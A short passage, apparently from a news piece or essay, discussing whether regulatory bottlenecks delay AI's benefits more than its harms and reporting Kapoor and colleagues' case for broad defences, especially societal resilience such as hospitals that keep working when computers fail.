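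Who is right may depend on whether the machine, or the person using it, follows the rules. A company that wants to sell a medicine has to wait for approval, but someone who wants to release a poison doesn't. Bottlenecks might therefore delay the benefits of AI more than some of its harms. Kapoor and colleagues want many other kinds of defence, including making AI systems pursue the right goals, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is safer from attack by a teenager, a foreign government or an AI, whether or not the AI is generally intelligent.
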